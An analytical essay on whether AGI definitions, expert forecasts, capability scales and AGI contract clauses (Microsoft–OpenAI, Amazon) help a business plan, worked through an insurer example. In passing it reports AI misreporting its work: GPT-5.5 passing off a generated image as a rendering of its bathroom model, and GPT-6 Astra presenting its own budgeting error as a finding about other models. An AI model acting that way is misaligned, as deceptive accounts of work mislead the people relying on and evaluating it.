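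In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, the answers imply only about a 40% overall chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

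In a November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, and better than top experts at virtually everything, would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Their standard is at least as demanding as the panel's, so the definitions can't explain why their date is more than twenty years earlier.

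The forecasts differ largely because of new evidence and how much weight forecasters give it. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was speeding up the work. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such an acceleration by November had been less than 4%. The panel had answered about six months earlier. Its members might now choose earlier dates, but they would also have to accept that AI will keep accelerating its own development.

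People also give different dates for the same definition. In a survey for 2025 described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the 421 participants expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply by 2030. Grace and colleagues found a median of 2047 for the same definition. Participants in the later survey were hardly typical, since most followed a website about AI progress and many were worried about AI. Still, the evidence supports Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data. Fixing the definition therefore removes one source of confusion for planners, but they still have to decide which forecasters to believe.

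### Were forecasts of specific milestones too slow?

Forecasts of narrower events are easier to check. Participants in Epoch AI's analysis predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
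| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were mostly accurate for benchmarks and much less accurate for revenue and public opinion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Forecasters can therefore agree fairly well about next year's scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they draw different conclusions from those scores.

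Other groups usually underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

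The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Respondents to a December 2024 survey expected this in about 2054, according to Todd. The median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd writes that in September 2026, AI seems to have solved the one about fluid flow.

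That should make a planner suspicious of late dates for AGI, but it doesn't show how much earlier the dates should be. Forecasts that underestimated progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, may not underestimate progress in settling claims or managing staff.

### A firm with a three-year lead time

Suppose it is December 2026, and the insurance company needs three years to replace its claims software and retrain its staff. The directors have two forecasts from the same experts, based on the same evidence. The median date is the start of 2028 if AGI means AI that can do nearly all desk work, and the start of 2035 if it must also do physical work, such as inspecting a flooded house.

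Under the first definition, the company needs to be ready by 2028, so it should have started at the beginning of 2025 and must now start at once. Under the second, it needs to be ready by 2035 and can wait until 2032. If disappointing test results pushed both dates back by two years, to 2030 and 2037, it would still have to start now under the first definition and could still wait under the second. Whether the company has to act now depends on the definition, and this substantial change in the evidence doesn't alter the answer.

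The directors could do better than plan around the median. If starting now would waste £2 million if AGI is far off, and being unprepared would cost £20 million, a simple calculation favours starting when the chance of AGI within three years is above 10%. Under the looser definition, the chance is well above 10%, because the median forecast falls well within three years. Under the stricter definition, it might also be above 10%, if the experts think there is a 15% chance of AGI arriving that early. But the calculation makes sense only if the forecast is for the event that would cost the company £20 million, and the 2035 forecast is for a different event if the company's claims department works entirely at desks.

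Forecasters could reply that different events happen at different times, so a spread of dates is useful as long as each date is tied to its own consequence. The insurer could use the forecast for desk work to plan its claims department and the one for physical work to plan how many building inspectors to train. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for governments: base security measures on what AI can do, but adjust workforce policy in response to observed effects such as job losses. They also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own.

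The reply is convincing, and survey answers show why the events need to be kept separate. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both expectations could be right, but a recruitment plan should rest on answers to the second kind of question. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the first and over half expected the second, so the directors would also have to choose whose answers to use.

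They would also have to check those answers often. The expert panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. For 80% success, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

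## What does a company plan need, and do the scales supply it?

Whichever forecast the insurance company's directors believe, they have to turn it into decisions about recruitment, software and risk. For that they need an indicator clearly linked to their own claims work. It has to show how often a system gets a claim right, because a system that performs well on average can still make expensive mistakes. The directors also need to know what the system costs to run, and to see changes coming early enough to act. An AGI scale might help with early warning, but it is harder to see how it could show what a system would cost to run or how reliably it would handle the company's claims.

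### How reliable is reliable enough?

Take some invented figures. Each claim that AI settles correctly saves the company $20, and each error that nobody catches costs it $480 in wrong payments, complaints and legal fees. If p is the share of claims the system gets right, the average gain per claim is:

20p − 480(1 − p) = 500p − 480

Automation breaks even at 96% reliability (p = 0.96). At 95% the company loses $5 on the average claim, and at 98% it gains $10. Over 100,000 claims, that is a loss of $500,000 or a gain of $1 million, although most people would call both systems very good.

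The break-even point also depends on how the company works.

| Situation | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the system's decisions | 96% |
| Nobody checks, but the company's own staff already get 2% of claims wrong at the same cost | 94% |
| A checker costs $6 a claim, catches four errors in five and sends those claims back to staff | 88% |

A system that gets 90% of claims right makes $2.40 a claim with the checker, while one that gets 95% right loses money without it. The directors could therefore use the checker to lower the reliability they need by eight points without improving the model.

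Long processes require each step to be more reliable. Settling a claim might take 20 steps, from opening the file and reading the policy to sending the payment. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure spoils the claim, the whole process succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or 36%. To get 96% of claims right, the system would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps. This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. If every failure fell on the same 5% of claims, the other 95% would succeed, and a system that caught and corrected its own mistakes could do better still. The directors can't tell which case applies from the success rate of single steps, so they have to test the whole process.

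Neither "Competent" nor "57%" would help them with any of this. On Google DeepMind's grid, a Competent system matches at least the median skilled adult on most tasks. It might get 98% or 90% of claims right, depending on how good the median claims handler is, and claims might not be among the tasks where it meets that standard. GPT-5's 57% on the AGI Score is an average over ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't directly predict automation. A director who mistook it for a success rate would expect to lose $195 a claim. Another might see GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing and expect a profit, which would be just as unjustified.

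### What happens between the model and the result

Even a test of the right task can mislead if the task is only one stage of the work. Software development is a good example because developers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using the new tools.

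The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
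| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights for both inputs, the formula is:

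output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, so does output. If people do no more reviewing, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. A much better model may therefore add little output at a company whose reviewers are already busy.

Customers gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, the kind an insurer would care about most.

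In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. The company was a nearly ideal site for the study because it sold software with AI features and paid for AI tools without limiting their use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

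The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice, to about 1.5 times the earlier level on a strict estimate. Developers chose when to start, so the exact effect is uncertain. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse stayed flat, which is reassuring. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A director who looked only at the target would have missed this strain on reviewers.

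Timing matters even more for a plan. He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain for AI users after any of the three important model releases during the study. They couldn't see which model each developer was using, so this is weak evidence that better models made no difference. It does suggest that release dates would have been a poor guide to the company's output, and that the amount of practice its developers had with the tools was a much better one.

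### Tests on paid work

Tests that use whole pieces of paid work avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

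The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). This is very fast progress on work that clients paid for. Planners can also compare these scores with a price, which they can't do with an AGI level.

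The average project was worth about $580, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Five out of six attempts failed, so if it had used the whole budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, each would cost about $360. Both figures are upper limits on spending on the model, since some projects would have cost less than $150. They leave out the wages of whoever has to find the acceptable results among the failures.

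Errors can be difficult to find. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, but instead of a true rendering of the model, it submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.25% to 17.9%, though the AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An insurer whose supplier tests reliability this way could learn which product is better and still be badly wrong about how many errors to expect.

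High scores on such benchmarks also wouldn't mean that AI can do the whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance project comes with a brief, but employees spend much of their day working out what needs to be done.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Burnham works, ran a test closer to ordinary employment. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help.

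In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper warns that "a 65% score is still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, which no one would have decided to do based on the 65% average.

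Hong's (2026) follow-up in November, titled *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, included newer models, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch therefore couldn't trust even the two models that lead its own index of general capability to do its work unsupervised.

Small tests like this one are good for finding weaknesses but can't establish 96% reliability. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) has a similar limit. It uses ten programming tasks from private company code, and the best system, Fable 5.1, solved them in 38.8% of attempts. That is plainly too low for unsupervised work, but even a system that solved all ten might fail ten of the next hundred. The insurer can run a larger test because it has thousands of old claims. A system with a true reliability of 96% would have less than a 5% chance of getting 74 randomly chosen claims right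 in a row. A run of that length would therefore be fairly good evidence that a system was above the break-even point, as long as the old claims resembled the new ones and the system hadn't seen the answers.

Running costs are easier to work out. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written. A claim for which it read 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost $2.40. If it had to read the file ten times, the cost would be $16.80, which is most of the $20 saving, and the break-even reliability would rise from 96% to 99.4%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. The most capable system may therefore be the wrong one to buy, even though any AGI scale would rank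 it highest.

### Is a declaration of AGI any use to a business?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a company announces it has built AGI, by whatever definition, the announcement "is not an actionable event". They wrote this after OpenAI released its o3 model, which some commentators were already calling AGI.

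They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its effects on the war and world politics soon followed. They expect neither to be true of AGI. No level of capability has special significance, so people won't agree on when AI has become AGI. The economic effects will also be slow, because businesses first have to build useful products, train staff, reorganise work and settle legal questions. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy in this way.

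The economic definition of AGI, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is less practical than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard meeting it as a fact about the world, not a property of an AI system that someone could test in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. By the time anyone can confirm that a system meets the definition, its effects are already visible, so the definition can't serve as a warning. They advise businesses to adopt AI cautiously and to run careful experiments on their own important processes.

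The studies of programmers fit this argument. AI greatly increased the amount of code, but releases rose far less and the use of new apps didn't rise at all. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting between kinds of work rather than simply shrinking as AI improved, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

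But slow adoption across an economy doesn't mean slow adoption at every company. The software company in He and colleagues' study nearly doubled its pull requests in ten months. If a rival insurer did something similar with claims, the fact that most of the industry would take 20 years to catch up wouldn't help the directors. Slow adoption can even make early warning more valuable, because a company that needs three years to switch to AI, rather than a week, has to begin while the evidence is still incomplete.

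Narayanan and Kapoor probably go too far in claiming that a declaration of AGI has no implications for how businesses should plan. It might at least be a reason to run the old claims through the new model. That test would cost little, and the directors would base any larger decision on its result. But any major release would justify the same test, whether or not the developer called it AGI.

### Could the warning get shorter?

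A more serious objection is that AI may speed up its own development. If AI systems do much of the research that produces the next systems, how long improvements took in the past will become a poor guide to how long they will take in the future. On this view, a company's plan must account for general progress, even if the company cares about only one task.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI labs' own research. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and that its coding agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). METR also estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Hinchcliffe, an analyst who advises corporate technology chiefs, worries that AI's ability to automate office work is improving much faster than the economy can create new jobs and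 train people for them.

A sensible plan could fail if the pace of progress changes. Suppose the directors need a system that gets 96% of their test claims right, and expect it to take three years to get there from 90%. They therefore begin their three-year changeover at 90%. If progress then doubles in speed, the system will be good enough after 18 months, and the company will be 18 months late. To have three years' notice at the faster pace, it would have had to start at the score it had expected six years before 96%.

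Gradual improvement makes this easier to manage. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improved continuously across tasks, with little sign of it suddenly mastering narrow groups of them. If that holds, an insurer that repeats its test every few months should see its results rising before they reach 96%. But continuous improvement can still be fast, as the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% on the freelance projects within months shows. The study also covers only tasks that language models can attempt in text.

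Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the objection. They doubt that AI can accelerate its own development without limit, because data, computing power and experiments in the real world would still hold it back. They accept that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for AI that repeatedly improves itself. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or could improve itself without being AGI.

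This seems right, and it limits how far the objection supports AGI scales. The directors have good reason to watch how fast AI is improving, but an ordinal scale can't measure that speed. If a system moved from level 1 to level 2 in two years and from level 2 to level 3 in one, progress might have accelerated, or the second step might have been smaller. Direct measures of how much AI research is done by AI, together with the directors' own results on the same claims over time, would be more useful.

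### Can a company measure its own readiness?

The discussion so far concerns the technology. Several scales appear to help with organisational readiness, which was the difference between the two insurers that bought the same model.

Forrester's scale has four stages. Systems at the first, where Forrester placed Astra, do supervised work in a single domain. At the second, "independent" stage, they work across related domains with little oversight and can build systems for a whole department. At the third, they run long projects across a business or even found one. The fourth is superintelligence, which Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?* calls pure speculation and tells clients not to focus on. Despite the title, the stages rate AI, not the company. They could still usefully prompt a board to decide now who would supervise a system that works across claims, fraud and customer service.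 The stages don't include error rates or costs, so the board would have to find those elsewhere.

*AGI Readiness*, an assessment by the consultancy Envisioning, rates the company itself, with a full review recommended every year and updates every quarter. It covers AI infrastructure, the workforce, strategy, risk management and capacity for innovation. Most of these are sensible to review, but the signs of readiness include "AGI-first business models" and investment in AGI research partnerships, so a company can look readier just by committing more to AI. An insurer that tested a system, found it 93% reliable and sensibly declined to use it might look less ready than one that never ran the test. Envisioning, which sells the assessments, promises "no blind spots" but presents no evidence that companies with better assessments later get better results.

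Miles Brundage used "readiness" in a third way when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He treated whether they were on course to be ready in time as a separate question. His view carries some weight because his job had been to advise on readiness. But it is a judgement about safety and public policy, and an insurer can't convert it into a training budget. It also isn't tied to a scale, so two people who agreed with him in 2024 could disagree today about whether anything had improved.

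Readiness scores can predict results in some fields. The evidence from US defence programmes on technology readiness levels was mixed, but there is also some evidence on the Capability Maturity Model, which uses five levels to rate how disciplined a software organisation's methods are. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compared 30 products from a large technology firm. Products made with more mature methods had fewer defects. The methods took extra effort, but the firm saved more effort than that by having less to fix. The study covered only one firm, and the firm's better managers may have produced both the mature methods and the good products.

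The researchers could test that model because they could count defects and delays, and the firm had finished the products. Nobody can yet do the same for AGI readiness, since there is no agreed case of a company coping well or badly with AGI. A consultancy could run a more modest test by scoring several hundred companies now, publishing the scores, and then comparing the error rates, costs and staff turnover of similar companies with higher and lower scores two years later. The score would also have to predict these results better than something simple, such as how long a company's staff have been using AI.

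Preparation itself does seem to matter. He and colleagues note that the big computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work and taught new skills. In their own study, AI's gains were concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones, even though the same company had bought the same tools for both. A single readiness score for that company would have averaged the two, so its managers would have learned more from a list of which codebases were old.

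## What happened when a contract depended on AGI?

The insurance company also has a long software contract to consider, and a supplier might propose terms that change when AGI arrives. Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement like that for almost seven years. They revised its AGI terms at least twice, and in April 2026 they appear to have replaced them with fixed dates.

### "Pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI. Microsoft could therefore profit from the earlier technologies, while OpenAI kept AGI itself for its mission of benefiting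 humanity.

VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that the six directors on its board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* adds that Microsoft otherwise had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable product from Microsoft, and OpenAI's description gave Microsoft no part in the decision.

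The public didn't learn what test the board had to apply until 2026, when the 36-page contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used the wording of OpenAI's Charter almost exactly. The 2019 announcement, however, had described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to world-expert level. A system could fit that description by mastering many sciences and still be unable to do most paid work.

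The Charter's wording is hard to apply in a dispute. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. Suppose a system outperformed people at all desk work, and desk work made up 45% of jobs but 55% of wages. OpenAI's lawyers could measure by wages and conclude that the system was AGI, while Microsoft's could measure by jobs and conclude that it wasn't.

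The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because industry insiders thought of AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft probably accepted such a loose condition in such a large contract because nobody expected to use it.

### The $100 billion test

The next version came from a 2023 agreement that neither company had published when The Information described it in December 2024. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the Charter-style wording,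 so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

This protected Microsoft well, because OpenAI couldn't cut it off by declaring AGI until its systems could earn the early investors everything they could claim. That mattered a great deal to Microsoft, which set a target of $92 billion in returns on its early investments in planning documents from early 2023, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from the trial.

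But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. An ordinary chatbot with a billion subscribers, each bringing in $10 of profit a year, would earn $100 billion in ten years. A system that outperformed every scientist might earn nothing if its owner gave it away or sold it at a loss to win customers. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so under this test "AGI" could have been years away regardless of what the models could do.

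The test was also less measurable than it looks. An auditor can confirm that a company has made $100 billion, but the reported wording required only that its systems have the *ability* to make it, which depends on future prices, costs and competitors. OpenAI might have declared AGI based on a business plan, and Microsoft might have objected that the plan was too optimistic. It is unclear from the reports who would have resolved such a dispute.

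### The expert panel

In October 2025, as part of a wider restructuring, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could act only after OpenAI made such a declaration.

A declaration of AGI also mattered less under the October terms. Under the previous deal, it would have ended Microsoft's access, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the October terms, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. The table compares these terms with those that replaced them in April 2026. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API is the connection other companies' software uses to reach a model.

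| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
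| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended |

OpenAI still had a lot to gain from a successful declaration. Microsoft reportedly receives roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Transformer. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, Microsoft's share would be $6 billion, and each month the panel deliberated would be worth $500 million to Microsoft.

Neither company published who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what standard they would apply. OpenAI declined to give further details, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In a joint statement with Microsoft the following February, OpenAI (2026) said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding were unchanged, but did not reveal the definition. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would need specialists in AI and work to judge the Charter's wording,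 accountants to judge the investors' profits, or both.

The panel is defensible because a contract doesn't have to establish what AGI really is. It only needs a decision that both sides must accept, which a panel could at least provide. But without a clear criterion, that decision depends heavily on who the panellists are, so the companies would have ended up arguing about appointments instead of AGI. Panellists like Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, would have verified almost any declaration, while those like Bach, whose standard is much stricter, would have rejected it.

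OpenAI's leaders were losing interest in the term "AGI". Altman called it "hugely overloaded" on the day of the announcement. According to The Decoder, he and Pachocki preferred the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. This goal is narrower, but a contract based on it would also depend on an undefined term.

### Why the clause disappeared

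On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced, without mentioning AGI, that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes, "as far as I can tell", that the AGI clause is dead. Foley (2026) reads the new wording the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are very likely right about the payments, licence and exclusivity, since each now has a fixed end date or no longer depends on AGI. It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's rights to the research methods.

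The companies said they made the change for simplicity, flexibility and "greater predictability", and did not say that the definition had been unworkable. Analysts offered commercial explanations. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities argued in the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) that the change put OpenAI on a stronger path to a stock-market listing and helped make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI. Foley quotes one colleague who thought the change would distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers, and another who saw a general move towards buying from several AI suppliers.

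Those reasons would be enough to explain the change even if everyone had agreed on what AGI meant, but the vague definition may still have contributed. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would find it awkward to explain that about a fifth of its revenue goes to a partner until an unnamed panel applies an unpublished test. This is an inference that nobody involved has confirmed.

The new terms make disputes less likely. Under them, Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" in September 2026 had no effect on the payments. Under the October agreement, it could have started an argument about whether he had just made a declaration worth billions of dollars.

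The 2019 clause was meant to keep AGI from any investor. A fixed date is clearer, but it can't do that. Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. OpenAI had already conceded most of this in October 2025, when it extended the licence to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", which it did not describe.

### Did Amazon's investment depend on AGI?

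A second AGI condition may have existed alongside the first for a few months. On February 25, 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about terms still under negotiation. Under those terms, Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In its announcement two days later, OpenAI mentioned only "certain conditions".

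Amazon's securities filings give more precise terms for almost everything except the milestone. According to GeekWire, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if there were an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event". The filing blacks out the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event, which would give Amazon five business days to pay. Under the filing, the obligation would lapse after December 31, 2028.

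GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that the hidden event was not AGI. He had told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The remark doesn't quite rule out AGI, because the Amazon condition would have released money, not stopped a deal. If the event was AGI, OpenAI had reason to want it recognised under both contracts, so that it could collect from Amazon and stop paying Microsoft.

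As far as outsiders can tell, Amazon paid without waiting for either event. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Drecksler (2026) notes in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that the filing doesn't identify which milestones released the money.

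The best explanation comes from the Financial Times, by way of an AI-generated Chinese summary, 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026). According to the summary, OpenAI had reached neither of the two milestones, an IPO and a major technological breakthrough. People familiar with the deal said that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which allowed Amazon's cloud service to supply OpenAI. If so, Amazon didn't need to waive a condition, because the terms in the filings had always allowed early payment, and its decision depended on whether it could do business with OpenAI, not on AGI.

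### What should a contract use instead?

The Microsoft and Amazon deals relied on dates, money, events and expert judgement. A contract writer who wants terms to follow the technology more closely could also specify a test.

| Trigger | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Both sides can check it without help | It takes no account of what AI can do by then |
| A revenue or profit figure | Auditors can check past results | It measures commercial success, which prices and accounting choices also affect |
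| A score on a named test | It responds to actual capability | Developers can train for the test, and the result depends on the harness |
| An expert panel | It can weigh evidence that no formula foresaw | It needs a criterion, and the choice of experts can decide the result |

A fixed date suits contract terms that have little to do with a model's capability, such as Microsoft's revenue share. Those payments repay a partner for its support, and there is no obvious reason why a more capable model should end them. The total cap in the April agreement is a sensible use of a financial trigger, because it limits how much Microsoft can receive without being treated as a definition of intelligence.

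Events are useful too, if both sides know who controls them. Everyone can see whether a company has gone public, but in the Amazon deal OpenAI could largely choose when to go public, and so when to demand the money.

A contract that names a test would also have to fix the version, the harness, the number of attempts and who runs it. Otherwise each side could quote a different score for the same system, as could have happened with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The October agreement contained a different kind of technical limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but better methods may let a later model do more with less computing power. The companies didn't publish those thresholds either.

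An expert panel works best when the question is narrow. Three experienced claims handlers could probably agree on whether a system had applied a policy's flood exclusion correctly, but they would have no special ability to judge whether it was generally intelligent.

Suppose the insurance company's supplier offers a low price that will triple "on the arrival of AGI". The directors should ask what the supplier is worried about. If it thinks a much better system will be worth more to the insurer, the contract can tie the price rise to the system's performance. For example, the higher price could apply once the system correctly settles 98% of a random sample of recent claims without help, as judged by an auditor both companies chose. The contract could also end on a fixed date, in case the test stops working well.

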